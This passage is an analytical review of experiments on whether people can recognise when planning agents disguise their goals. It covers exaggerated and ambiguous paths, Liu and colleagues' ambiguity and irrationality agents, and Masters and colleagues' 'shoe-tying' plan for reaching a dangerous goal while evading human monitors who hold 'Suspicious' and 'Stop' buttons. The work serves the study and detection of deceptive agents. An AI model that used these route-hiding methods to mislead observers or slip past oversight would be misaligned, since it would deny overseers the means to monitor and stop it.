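Each person saw only one clip, so the curves combine answers from different people and don't record anyone changing their mind. It is still reasonable to think that someone who watched the whole path would have done so if most viewers of the middle clip name the decoy and most viewers of the late clip name the real goal. A gradual recovery in the curve could mean that everyone slowly became less sure of the decoy, or that each person changed their mind suddenly at a different moment. Finding out when an observer starts to doubt an agent requires knowing which happened, and a slider could show it.

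### Obstacles and extra goals

Dragan and colleagues' discs moved through mostly open space. Savas and colleagues tested exaggerated paths on grids with obstacles, which make good exaggerated paths harder to find. They compared their own planning method with two earlier ones.

Dragan and colleagues' method starts from the shortest path and improves it a little at a time, so it can get stuck on a path that no small change would improve. Masters and Sardina's method goes to a decoy first and then to the real goal. Savas and colleagues' method searches the whole map at once. It gives each step a penalty of one minus the simulation value, which measures how far the most likely wrong goal is ahead of the real one. The penalty is almost zero for a step that strongly suggests the decoy and nearly two for a step that reveals the real goal, so the route with the lowest total penalty misleads without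 too much wandering.

In the first experiment, 320 people on Mechanical Turk watched an agent move on a nine-by-nine grid with two goals. Each person saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path, guessed which goal the agent was heading for, and rated their confidence from one to five.

| How the agent chose its path | How long it misled viewers |
|---|---|
| Savas and colleagues' method | Up to the 50% clip |
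| Decoy first, then the real goal | Up to the 50% clip |
| Dragan and colleagues' method | Not beyond the 25% clip; after that, viewers named the real goal with high confidence |
| Shortest path | Produced about a tenth as many wrong answers as Savas and colleagues' method |

Savas and colleagues' paths produced twice as many wrong answers as those from Dragan and colleagues' method. The exaggeration that had worked so well in open space stopped misleading people early on this grid. How long people stay misled depends heavily on the map and on how the path goes round its obstacles, so a figure such as "misled until halfway" in one experiment doesn't apply to another. The percentages also refer to each path's own length, so halfway along a detour comes later, and after more movement, than halfway along the shortest path.

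Savas and colleagues describe an experiment with four methods and 320 people, but their figures for the effect of the method (F(2, 228) = 27.344, p < 0.001) fit three methods and 240 people. Either the test left out one method or their report contains an error. The differences between methods were large, so this may not change the conclusion, but it makes the exact figures less trustworthy.

Their second experiment had four goals and 240 viewers, who named the goal they thought most likely and then the second most likely. A random first guess among four goals is wrong 75% of the time, so these error rates aren't comparable with those from the two-goal grid.

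Savas and colleagues found no significant difference between their own method and Dragan and colleagues' in how often viewers' first guesses were wrong, or in how confident viewers were in those wrong guesses. But when they counted an answer as wrong only if both the first and second guesses missed the real goal, errors fell sharply for Dragan and colleagues' method and hardly at all for their own (p < 0.001 for the difference between the two). Many viewers misled by Dragan and colleagues' paths named the real goal as their second guess, while those misled by Savas and colleagues' paths had mostly ruled it out and would presumably have needed more evidence to reconsider it.

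The layout also happened to test an honest agent. The decoy closest to the real goal lay on the way to it, so the path that visited this decoy first was identical to the shortest path. This path misled fewer people than Savas and colleagues' path did, but viewers' errors also fell sharply once second guesses counted, so many of them must have named a wrong goal first and the real one second. An agent that takes the most direct route can therefore mislead people because it has to pass another possible destination on the way.

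### Reasons and excuses

Dragan and colleagues' third experiment with clips replaced the disc with a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Each of 120 people saw either a direct reach or an exaggerated one, in a clip that stopped at one of three points. The exaggerated reach misled far more people (F(1, 117) = 150.81, p < .0001). This time the stopping point had no significant effect, and there was no clear recovery even when the clip included the start of the turn.

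Most viewers said they relied on the direction of the movement and how close the hand was to each bottle, and a few mentioned the hand's orientation, the elbow or the robot's gaze. Some misled viewers judged the robot as if it had a human arm: "If it were me, that's the one I would be going for".

When the arm began to turn towards its real target, some viewers found a reason to keep their first answer. One thought that "jerking to my left was to adjust it arm to move right". Another, mentioned earlier, thought the robot was adjusting its grip. Both had already settled on a bottle, and they explained the movement that didn't fit as a mechanical adjustment.

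People probably make more of these excuses for an arm than for a disc. Few people know how a robot's shoulder and elbow have to move, so almost any odd motion could seem necessary. A disc can slide in any direction and has no obvious reason to take a detour. This might explain why viewers recovered by the end of most of the disc's deceptive paths but not clearly with the arm. But the paths and stopping points also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some players in Dragan and colleagues' later game with a real robot made the same kind of excuse.

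A few viewers named the right bottle from the beginning, but their reasoning was equally poor because it relied on false claims about how the arm worked. One thought the robot had moved its arm far enough forward to swing it round to the other bottle. These viewers count as not misled, although they hadn't noticed a trick.

Bobko and colleagues count inventing an explanation for a discrepancy as part of suspicion. These viewers invented one, but it was harmless. Suspicion also requires the thought that the agent may mean ill, which the experiments didn't measure. They recorded only what viewers took the goal to be and how confident they were. Someone who named the right bottle after the turn may have thought that the robot had tried to fool them, that it had changed its mind, or that they had misjudged it at first.

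Asking people how much they trust a robot would not necessarily show whether they suspect it of deception. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) uses a similar method with robots moving near pedestrians. Each participant watches ten clips, predicts the robot's next move, rates their confidence and then says how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people. A person could trust a robot not to bump into anyone and still suspect that it was hiding its destination.

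In another study by Dragan and colleagues, one participant did think about suspicion while acting as the deceiver. The researchers asked six people to reach for objects on a table with their own arms and disguise which object they wanted. Three exaggerated, reaching towards the wrong object and changing course just before they got there. One lined up the hand with the wrong object first, and another used the torso more than the arm.

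The sixth participant moved towards the wrong object in an ordinary way, explaining that in a game, an exaggerated movement would make the opponent suspect a trick. The exaggerated path may therefore work best on viewers who are not thinking about deception, and the clips tested it mainly on people whose only task was to name a goal.

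## People warned of deception: the honest agent misread early, the deceptive one late

Viewers of Dragan and colleagues' clips had no particular reason to expect a trick, but Liu and colleagues warned their participants of one before asking them to judge paths at the 25%, 50% and 75% checkpoints. Participants misjudged even the honest agent early in the path, and the deceptive agents were still misleading them at the 75% checkpoint. A simple algorithm made neither mistake on the same kind of paths.

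The experiment had no unwarned group, did not require participants to say whether they suspected anything, and used a scoring method that can make guesswork look like successful deception. It therefore doesn't establish that warned people suspect honest agents and still fail to notice deceptive ones.

### Two ways to hide a destination

Liu and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving rewards. A reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each action earns. In the path experiments, the agent gained 10,000 points for reaching its real goal, and lost one point for each step up, down or sideways and about 1.4 for each diagonal step. Anyone who worked out the reward function would therefore know the agent's real goal.

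The agents used tables called Q-functions, which list the total reward an agent can expect after each possible action in each place. Liu and colleagues trained one Q-function for the real goal and one for each decoy. An agent used these to calculate, for each goal, how much effort its path so far would have wasted if it had been heading there. It then converted the wasted effort into probabilities, with an exponential formula much like the one described earlier, to estimate how likely an observer would think each goal was.

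The ambiguity agent picks the action that will leave this imagined observer most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g)

Entropy is zero when the observer is sure of one goal and highest when all the goals are equally likely. Suppose there are three goals, and one move would leave their probabilities at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, while another would leave them at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The entropies are 1.37 and 1.16, so the agent takes the first move.

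The agent considers only moves that bring it closer to its real goal, because otherwise it might never arrive. It also drops any decoy that its path has made implausible. Without this rule, the agent zigzagged across one open map, trying to keep every destination likely. With the rule, it dropped one decoy at each of three turns and took a shorter route.

The irrationality agent borrows an idea from Masters and Sardina, whose program becomes less confident when an agent wastes effort. Liu and colleagues turned the idea round and built an agent that wastes effort on purpose. Its irrationality score is one plus the effort its path has wasted for whichever goal the path fits best. A path that is efficient for any goal, even a decoy, gets the minimum score of 1. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

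(1 − α) × value of the action for reaching the real goal + α × irrationality

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and an agent with a weight of 0 is honest. Liu and colleagues tested weights of 0.3 and 0.5, although they label the second agent 0.6 in their results. On one map, the 0.3 agent first moved away from both destinations and spent so long in a corner that its path there looks like a solid block.

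Both designs hide the agent's true destination. Neither agent tries to convince anyone that it is going to a decoy, although it may happen to move towards one.

### What the algorithm concluded

Liu and colleagues made 40 maps from five layouts. Three layouts were grids of 49 by 49 squares: one open, one with a few large obstacles and one with many small ones. The other two were grids of 100 by 100 squares, one with large islands and one with rooms and corridors. They made eight versions of each layout by changing the number of goals (three or five), the rewards and the position of the real goal.

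A naive goal recognition program estimated the agent's goal at every 10% of each path's length. The table gives the average simulation value, which is how much more likely the program rated the most likely wrong goal than the real one.

| Agent | Mean simulation value | Standard deviation | Difference from the honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | 0.17 | |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | 0.18 | p = .04 |
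| Irrationality, weight 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.24 | p = .009 |
| Irrationality, weight 0.5 or 0.6 | −0.009 | 0.21 | p < .001 |

These tests have 98 degrees of freedom, which implies that the averages cover 50 maps, probably including ten from the video game Pac-Man. The human participants saw only the other 40, so none of these figures has an exact human counterpart.

By 75% of the way along the path, the program's average was below zero for all the deceptive agents, so it usually favoured the real goal. This is only weak evidence that the program recovered quickly, because some of the more irrational agent's paths were over four times as long as the shortest route. A quarter of such a path is as long as the honest agent's whole journey.

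The program never scored the honest agent above zero, but this isn't evidence that it is good at judging honesty. With equal priors, it couldn't have given a score above zero, for the reason given earlier. Any observer who sometimes makes a mistake about an honest agent will do worse.

### What 69 people concluded

With 40 maps, four agents and three checkpoints, there were 480 partial paths. Liu and colleagues recruited 69 people on Mechanical Turk, and each judged 38 partial paths chosen at random. This gave 2,622 answers, five or six for each partial path.

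Participants took 11.5 minutes on average and received four dollars. They spent about 18 seconds on each path, including paths in a maze of 100 by 100 squares with five destinations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people had little incentive to answer correctly, and they don't mention checking for careless answers.

Unlike Dragan and colleagues' viewers, these participants could use what they had seen on earlier paths to judge later ones. If the selection was completely random, a typical participant saw about 25 of the 40 maps, many of them more than once. Someone who had seen three-quarters of a path might later recognise its first quarter. This should have made people more accurate, so it doesn't help to explain their errors.

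People's accuracy was close to chance at the 25% checkpoint. It improved as they saw more of the path but stayed below the program's, even for the honest agent. Early on, the honest agent's average simulation value was above zero, meaning that some wrong goal was ahead of the real one. For the deceptive agents, the value was still above zero at 75%. The deceptive agents did better on maps with five goals than on maps with three.

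Liu and colleagues write that people "considered" an agent deceptive, meaning that they gave a wrong destination more confidence than the real one. Participants only divided their confidence among the destinations and were never asked whether the agent was deceptive. Someone who gave a decoy 50% and the real goal 30% may have thought that the agent was honest and was going to the decoy. The scores measure how far people were misled and don't record suspicion.

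On maps with three goals, participants at the 75% checkpoint answered slightly more accurately about the ambiguity agent than about the honest one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise because the difference was under 3%, and they are probably right, since there were only about 110 answers for each agent on those maps. But if people were about equally accurate about both agents, it's odd that the ambiguity agent still counted as misleading at that checkpoint when the honest one had misled people only early on. The mistakes about the ambiguity agent may have been concentrated on a single decoy, which would raise its score. The account of the human results includes no significance tests that would help settle this.

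### How guesswork can count as being misled

When there are more than two goals, a guesser has more wrong goals to choose from than right ones, which pushes the simulation value above zero.

Suppose a participant has no idea where the agent is going and puts 100% on one of n destinations at random. With probability 1/n, the guess is right, and the score is 0 − 1 = −1. With probability (n − 1)/n, the guess is wrong, and the score is 1 − 0 = +1. The average is:

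(n − 1)/n − 1/n = 1 − 2/n

This is 0.33 with three goals and 0.60 with five. A participant who knows just as little but spreads their confidence evenly scores 0. So equally ignorant participants can get very different scores, depending only on how willing they are to commit to an answer.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with less extreme answers. Suppose someone gives three goals 50%, 30% and 20%, regardless of which is the real one. The score is −0.2 if the favourite is the real goal, 0.2 if the second choice is, and 0.3 if the last choice is, for an average of 0.1. With three or more goals, any uneven answer that is unrelated to the real goal will average above zero. With two goals, the average is zero.

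Liu and colleagues do not say whether they scored each answer and then averaged the scores, or averaged the answers first. If they averaged the answers to each partial path before scoring it, many of the random guesses would have cancelled out, but not all, because each path had only five or six answers.

| Number of goals | Chance of guessing right | Average score, each answer scored separately | Average score, five answers combined first |
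|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.22 |

People can also do much better than chance and still appear to be misled. If 40% of participants put everything on the right goal out of five, they are right twice as often as guessers would be. Their individual scores would still average +0.20, because the average falls below zero only when more than half of such answers are correct.

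The honest agent could count as deceptive even if only some people were guessing. Suppose that on the five-goal maps, a fifth of the early answers about it were careless guesses and the rest matched the algorithm at −0.10. The average would be 0.2 × 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.10, or +0.04, which would count as deceptive.

This seems to be the simplest explanation for the early misreading. It doesn't assume that people were suspicious, and it fits the finding that people at 25% did little better than chance. It also predicts the higher scores on maps with five goals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the additional decoys.

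This explanation fits the late result less well, because by 75% of the path people were no longer just guessing. Another possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues averaged people's scores over the path so far, as they did with the program's, so errors at 25% still counted against people at 75%.

### Whether the warning caused the early mistakes

Liu and colleagues suggest that people misread the honest agent because they expected it to move toward a false goal. If so, people may have taken its real direction for a feint and judged another goal more likely.

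This policy would have been reasonable in some ways, because three of the four agents were deceptive and they produced about three-quarters of the paths. But those agents were trying to be ambiguous or erratic, so viewers who watched for feints were expecting the wrong kind of deception.

The chance-level accuracy at 25% neither confirms nor refutes this idea. If most viewers had rejected the apparent goal, they should have picked the honest agent's real goal less often than chance. But if some viewers rejected it while others trusted the path, their combined accuracy could have been the same as if everyone had guessed.

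The two-goal studies without a warning show that people can read an honest path early. Few of Dragan and colleagues' viewers misread the straight path, and few of Savas and colleagues' misread the shortest path on the two-goal grid. But besides giving no warning, these studies used simpler layouts than Liu and colleagues' study, had only two goals, and showed each viewer one clip instead of 38. With two goals, guessing also can't push the score above zero. When Savas and colleagues used four goals, some viewers first guessed the wrong goal even for a shortest path, though they reported no warning.

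*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a warning by telling half of its 320 participants beforehand that the study was about deception and the other half only afterwards. Participants watched a team of agents on a grid with three goals. Half of the team went to one goal and half to another, and participants had to work out which two. They saw five sample paths, which grew longer in five stages. Some people watched an honest team, others a team that exaggerated towards a decoy pair of goals, and others a team that kept its choice ambiguous.

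Chen and colleagues found that the warning made no consistent difference, whether the team was honest, exaggerating or ambiguous. They had expected it to make deception less effective, but the reason they gave implies the opposite. They thought warned people would second-guess themselves and score lower, and in this study a lower score meant that the team had misled people more.

This is some evidence that a warning by itself doesn't make people misread honest agents, but not strong evidence, because each group had only about 40 people and everyone judged the same small map. Anyone who names two goals out of three must get at least one right, which leaves less room for a warning to lower the score. Liu and colleagues' participants may also have kept the warning in mind because they saw one odd path after another, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants judged a single team.

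Teo and colleagues did find an effect of expecting deception. In their second experiment, 100 people played detective. They saw an apartment with two suspects and a pile of crumbs, then moved a slider to show who had probably taken a snack from the fridge. Half knew the culprit was a thief who wanted to avoid leaving incriminating crumbs. These detectives were less certain than those who thought somebody had simply fetched a snack.

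The detectives were partly right to be more uncertain, because a cunning thief's crumbs do reveal less. Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but struggle to reason about other people's. They also say the detectives' uncertainty could have another explanation.

However, a warning that only makes people less certain would not produce Liu and colleagues' result. Uncertain people spread their confidence more evenly across the possible goals, which brings the simulation value closer to zero whether it was positive or negative. To push it above zero, a warning would have to make people favour particular wrong goals, or make them disregard the evidence and pick a goal at random.

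The second seems quite possible. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt the obvious interpretation but doesn't give them a better one. *ℵ-IPOMDP* describes a program in a similar position. When another agent's behaviour doesn't match the program's predictions, it can infer that it faces an opponent it has no model of, but it can then no longer use its models to plan the best response.

### Whether people need to see more of the path

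Liu and colleagues explain the late result by saying that people need more of the path than the algorithm does to make an accurate judgement. The program has the exact length of the shortest route from every square to every goal. A person has to judge by eye whether a detour round an island of obstacles makes more sense for one goal than for another. On a large map, a lead of three or four steps is enough for the program to rate one goal as almost certain, but few people would notice it.

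Caution can explain why someone favours the real goal only slightly, but not why they favour a wrong one. Suppose the algorithm gives the real goal 90%, while a cautious person reading the same evidence gives it 45% and splits the rest equally between two decoys. That person still rates the real goal most likely and scores −0.18. To score above zero, they must rate a wrong goal more likely than the real one. Some people probably did, and research on goal recognition without deception suggests why.

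In simple settings, people reason much as the algorithms do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) found that people watching simplified displays made approximately rational guesses about goals. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) used harder problems and found some systematic differences.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded five. Participants first played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. They solved each puzzle or pressed a button if they thought it was impossible. They then watched someone else play and judged which of two targets the player had in mind.

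People responded strongly to a single revealing move by the player. In one set of puzzles, only one of the targets was reachable, and participants gave it an average probability of 0.56 before any move. This rose to 0.81 after one move towards it and fell to 0.24 after one move in the opposite direction.

Participants also favoured targets that were easier to reach before they saw any evidence, and a simple formula based on the length of the shortest solution predicted these preferences well (r = 0.91). In some puzzles, Zhang and colleagues chose moves for the player that were equally efficient for both targets. A standard algorithm of Ramirez and Geffner's type gives the two targets equal probability here. Participants rated the easier target at 0.69 before seeing the moves and at 0.86 afterwards, or 0.75 if the player had stopped to think for a long time.

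If the honest player had been heading for the harder target, a person who gave the easier one 0.86 would have been badly misled. Their simulation value would have been 0.86 − 0.14, or 0.72, while the algorithm's would have been zero. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of gap for their honest agent, but here nobody had mentioned deception.

Chen and colleagues saw signs of a similar preference for nearby goals. People scored higher when an honest team was going to the nearer pair of goals than to the farther pair. Because the nearer pair was on the right of the screen, the researchers repeated the experiment with the map mirrored, keeping answers from 315 people, and found much the same pattern. Another possible explanation, they point out, is that the paths to the farther pair were harder to read because they came close to a last deceptive point.

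The position of the real goal varied across Liu and colleagues' maps, so a preference for close or easy goals would have helped people on some maps and hurt them on others. These effects could balance out with two goals, but with three or five, a preference unrelated to the real goal pushes the average score above zero, as random guessing does.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models in which the player worked out the best solution in advance fitted people's answers much worse than models in which the player looked a few moves ahead and planned along the way. This may matter for Liu and colleagues' honest agent, which always took the best route, because the best route through a maze sometimes starts by leading away from the goal. A viewer who expects an agent to find its way as it goes might take those first moves as a sign that it has a different goal.

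A general bias in how people weigh evidence may explain both the early mistakes and the late ones. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the same is true of paths, viewers would draw overconfident conclusions from the first quarter, which reveals little, and then be too slow to change their minds when the path became clear. Nobody seems to have tested this with moving agents.

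People who are impatient, prefer nearby goals and judge distances poorly could have produced both results without suspecting deception. The warning may still have had an effect.

### Later agents, tested mainly against programs

Later researchers have improved these deceptive agents considerably, but mostly without testing them on people. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) used the same 40 maps and a naive program as the observer. They cite the experiment with 69 people as evidence that ambiguity also works against human observers who aren't naive. That experiment is weak evidence for the claim, since people had nearly as much trouble with the honest agent early on.

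Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity agent worked well only if it knew in advance how its environment behaved. If it had to learn by trial and error, it practised the honest route to each goal and learned little about the places a deceptive route passes through. They designed a new agent that practises deceiving while it learns. Its routes were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity agent when it also learned by trial and error.

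They also noticed that a failure could look like successful deception. When the older agent got lost and never reached its goal, the observer program kept giving that goal a low probability, so the agent appeared very deceptive. Wandering agents may have benefited in the same way in the human experiment, because an observer can hardly identify an agent's destination if the agent isn't getting any closer to it.

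In another test, a simulated pirate tried to work out the agent's goal and reach it first. The pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of the runs and the new deceptive agent in 54%, a smaller improvement than Lewis and Miller had expected. Often the agent's detour made the pirate less confident of the real goal, but the pirate still rated that goal most likely, so it kept going the right way while the agent lost time. Sometimes the pirate fell for a decoy, but the decoy lay on the way to the real goal.

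The same distinction applies to human observers. Liu and colleagues' scores change whenever people's confidence shifts, but a guard who goes from 80% to 60% sure that an agent is heading for a particular goal will probably still stand in front of that goal.

Other work has changed the model of the observer but has not gone back to studying people. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) considers an observer that watches an agent many times and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer its reward function from its behaviour. The paper proves that an existing method, which tries to hide the reward function by making the agent act as unpredictably as possible, reveals a good deal to such an observer. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) still models the observer with essentially the same formula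 as Savas and colleagues.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Liu and colleagues' existing data might already answer part of the question, because they show which wrong destinations people favoured when judging the honest agent. Viewers who suspected a feint should have favoured destinations the agent was moving away from, those who misjudged distances should have favoured destinations that still looked plausible, and careless viewers should have shown no pattern.

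A new experiment could go further by showing the same paths to warned and unwarned people. The explanations predict different results for the honest agent at the first checkpoint:

| Main cause of the early mistakes | Unwarned people, several goals | Warned people, two goals |
|---|---|---|
| The warning makes people expect a feint | The real goal is ahead | The wrong goal is often ahead |
| People need more of the path, or prefer easy goals | Much the same mistakes as warned people | Mistakes on some maps, depending on the layout |
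| Random guesses inflate the score | Above zero, as for warned people | About zero |

Researchers could also show people only honest agents, only deceptive agents, or different mixtures of the two. If people trust honest paths less after seeing several strange ones, the mixture would matter more than the warning.

Participants would also need to answer a direct question, such as how likely it is that the agent is trying to mislead them. If suspicion causes the mistakes, people who think deception is likely should be the ones who bet against the apparent goal. The question might itself make people suspicious, but this is less of a problem if they have already been warned. A third group could get the warning without the question, to show whether the question changes people's guesses.

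Finally, the same person would need to judge one path from beginning to end. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the answers at 25% and 75% usually came from different people looking at different maps, so they don't show anyone changing their mind. Neither do the answers about Dragan and colleagues' clips. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants follow an agent that makes honest mistakes on the way to its goal, and they say at several points which goals seem most likely. The same procedure, with deceptive agents added and a question about deceit at each point, would show whether people begin to suspect an agent before or after they work out where it is going.

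## Pressing a button at the moment of suspicion

Masters and colleagues (2026) gave viewers a "Suspicious" button they could press at any point in a video, which comes closer than checkpoints to showing when people begin to suspect a trick. On average, viewers pressed it much later for deceptive agents than for agents that went openly to a dangerous goal. But the deceptive agents took longer routes, and since viewers flagged both kinds about equally often, the timing of a press may show when they saw danger rather than deceit.

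### Three settings and three buttons

Masters and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person watched 15 videos, five from each of three settings, and the experiment produced 430 valid trials.

In the warehouse, robots are supposed to push heavy boxes to one of three storage areas, as in the game Sokoban. Participants read that somebody might have manipulated some of the robots into stealing boxes through one of two doorways. In the hospital, robots move between rooms and can recharge at any of three points. A manipulated robot would try to touch one of two MRI scanners, which would be dangerous. In the delivery setting, trucks and planes carry packages of chemicals in three colours to three destinations. Any destination can take any package, but all three colours in one place could make an explosive. Participants also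 read that the robots, drivers and pilots knew someone might be watching.

Pressing "Suspicious" notified security and unlocked a "Stop" button, which halted the agent. Participants who were confident that the agent meant no harm could press "Safe", which ended the video. Each button worked only once per video, and participants could not undo a press.

### The shoe-tying plan and the other routes

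In each setting, participants saw one video of each of five behaviours. A harmless agent took the shortest route to a safe goal, and an openly dangerous one took the shortest route to a dangerous goal. The other three agents also reached a dangerous goal, but by other routes.

The obfuscating agent kept the dangerous goal and at least one safe goal about equally likely for as long as it could. The loitering agent took the shortest route until it was about one radius of maximum probability from the dangerous goal. It then moved randomly for a fixed number of steps before finishing the trip.

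The deceptive agent followed what Masters and colleagues call a shoe-tying plan. The name comes from films in which a detective who is following a suspect stops to tie a shoelace or look in a shop window, to have an excuse for being there. A program builds the plan in three steps:

1. Find the shortest route to the dangerous goal and follow the first half of it.
2. Pick a random place that isn't one of the possible goals and take the shortest route there.
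3. If the agent is still outside the radius, start again from step 1. Otherwise, go straight to the dangerous goal.

Suppose a hospital robot starts 16 steps from a scanner and the radius is 3. It moves 8 steps towards the scanner, then 5 steps to an empty corner, which leaves it 11 steps away. It moves 5 steps towards the scanner, then 4 to a doorway, which leaves it 8 steps away. Then it moves 4 steps towards the scanner and 2 to a spot by the wall that happens to be 2 steps from the scanner. It is now inside the radius, so it goes straight to the scanner. The trip takes 30 steps instead of 16, and at every step the robot looks as if it is heading somewhere.

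Observers who see an exaggerated path guess the wrong goal, whereas those who see a robot walk to an empty corner may have no guess at all. The plan may also hide less than its designers intended. The random places aren't among the known goals, so a detour towards one doesn't necessarily meet the designers' own definition of a deceptive step. Half of each approach also lies on the shortest route to the real goal, where goal recognition programs work well.

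### What viewers pressed, and when

| Agent | Trials in which viewers pressed "Suspicious" | Average steps before pressing | Average distance from the nearest dangerous goal, in steps | Average steps from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Openly dangerous | 91.7% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Obfuscating | 84.7% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
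| Deceptive | 88.4% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

The agent's behaviour strongly affected whether viewers pressed "Suspicious" (F(4, 390.1) = 66.54, p < .001) and how many steps they waited before pressing it (F(4, 255.5) = 20.76, p < .001). Viewers flagged deceptive agents significantly later than loitering ones (p = .0023), but the difference between deceptive and obfuscating agents fell just short of significance (p = .058). The wait varied widely among viewers, with a standard deviation for deceptive agents of 16.7 steps, more than half the average.

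People stayed suspicious of the loitering agent for longest. The gap between "Suspicious" and "Stop" took up about 26% of its plan, compared with 8% to 12% for the other dangerous agents. This may be because suspicion ends when people become certain. Once a deceptive or obfuscating agent is inside the radius, it heads straight for its goal, which soon settles the viewer's doubts, but a loitering agent stays close to the goal without committing to it. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could use a loitering decoy to hold a guard's attention while a second agent pursued its own goal.

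However, the design widens this gap. Some viewers may have decided to stop the robot only when it moved toward the scanner, so they would have waited longer for a loitering robot no matter how suspicious they were. Viewers also flagged loitering agents six steps later than openly dangerous ones but at the same distance from the goal, which would be expected if many of them pressed the button while the agent was loitering.

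### How well the presses separated deceptive agents from harmless ones

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in one number. It assumes that each agent looks more or less suspicious to the viewer, that this impression varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the viewer presses the button when the impression passes some threshold. The number d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the curves for deceptive and harmless agents, in standard deviations:

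d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A hit rate of 88.4% gives 1.20 and a false-alarm rate of 23% gives −0.74, so d′ is about 1.93. A d′ of zero would mean viewers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart. At 1.93, a viewer who saw one of each side by side would find the deceptive one more suspicious about 91% of the time.

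The same rates show how readily viewers pressed. The usual measure is minus the average of the two z values, which is negative when viewers lean towards pressing. Here it was −0.23, a mild leaning. An observer who knew that four in five agents were dangerous and wanted only to be right as often as possible would have pressed more readily, with a value of about −0.72. Viewers' answers to a short questionnaire about taking risks did not predict who pressed "Suspicious".

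The calculation gives a very different answer when the comparison is with openly dangerous agents:

| Comparison | d′ |
|---|---|
| Openly dangerous against harmless | 2.12 |
| Deceptive against harmless | 1.93 |
| Loitering against harmless | 1.88 |
| Obfuscating against harmless | 1.76 |
| Deceptive against openly dangerous | −0.19 |

The last figure is slightly below zero. If viewers had been pressing the button because they detected deceit, they would have pressed it more for the agent that disguised its route than for the one that didn't. So the 1.93 shows that people could tell agents heading for danger from agents heading for safety, even when the dangerous ones took detours.

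These figures pool the responses of all 30 viewers. *Patterns of saliency and semantic features*, a study of people watching surveillance footage, calculated d′ separately for each participant from their ratings of how likely a clip was to end in violence. Pooling tends to make d′ too low when some people press readily and others hardly ever do. But each viewer in the button experiment saw only three harmless agents, too few to calculate a useful d′ for each person. With about 86 trials per behaviour, the true pooled value could easily lie between 1.5 and 2.4.

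### Why harmless deliveries looked suspicious

Viewers were most likely to flag a harmless agent in the delivery setting, where the odds of a false alarm were 46 times those in the hospital (p = .004) and 6.5 times those in the warehouse (p = .039).

Odds are the chance of a press divided by the chance of no press, so these ratios don't mean that there were 46 times as many false alarms. There were only about 20 in the experiment. If 15 had come from the deliveries, four from the warehouse and one from the hospital, the odds ratio would have been about 30 for deliveries compared with the hospital and 7 for deliveries compared with the warehouse. One more false alarm in the hospital would have cut the first ratio to about 14, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. With the original 15, four and one split and the same hit rate everywhere, d′ would be about 3.0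 in the hospital and 1.2 for the deliveries, so the overall figure of 1.93 might not describe either setting well.

The deliveries were harder to follow. A hospital or warehouse robot had at most five possible actions at each step, while the delivery agents often had more than 15, and viewers had to remember which colours had gone where. People in preliminary tests often had trouble interpreting the agents' actions. Masters and colleagues improved the instructions and slowed the animations, but the false alarms suggest that some viewers were still confused. Although the delivery plans were longer, viewers pressed the button soonest in this setting, after 17.3 steps on average, compared with 23.2 in the hospital and 27.8 in the warehouse.

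The rule about danger may have contributed too. In an early version, putting packages of the same chemical together was dangerous, and people stopped the agent as soon as it picked up two that matched. The final rule was meant to make dangerous intentions less obvious, but it also makes harmless ones harder to recognise. A truck that has brought two colours to the same destination may be one package away from making an explosive, or it may have finished its work. A viewer who raises the alarm at that point may understand the task but be unwilling to wait for the third package.

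Masters and colleagues did not test how well viewers understood each setting, so they can't separate confusion from reasonable caution. Still, someone who doesn't know what normal work looks like has little basis for dismissing an odd movement. The false-alarm rate measured with a robot crossing an open floor is probably lower than it would be for agents doing complicated work. To test this directly, researchers could show the same harmless deliveries to two groups, one of which had first practised making deliveries.

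False-alarm rates can also change over time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared two versions of an online game, played about four years apart, in which people judge whether a voice recording is real or computer-generated. Players of the later version caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the earlier 72.9%, but they called 35.9% of the real recordings fake, up from 27.3%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical, not worse at hearing fakes. The signal-detection calculation suggests that both happened, since d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92. If players had only become quicker to say "fake", they would also have caught more fakes. The later game used many more voice systems, including newer ones, so its fakes may just have been harder to spot.

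### Fear of harm and suspicion of deceit

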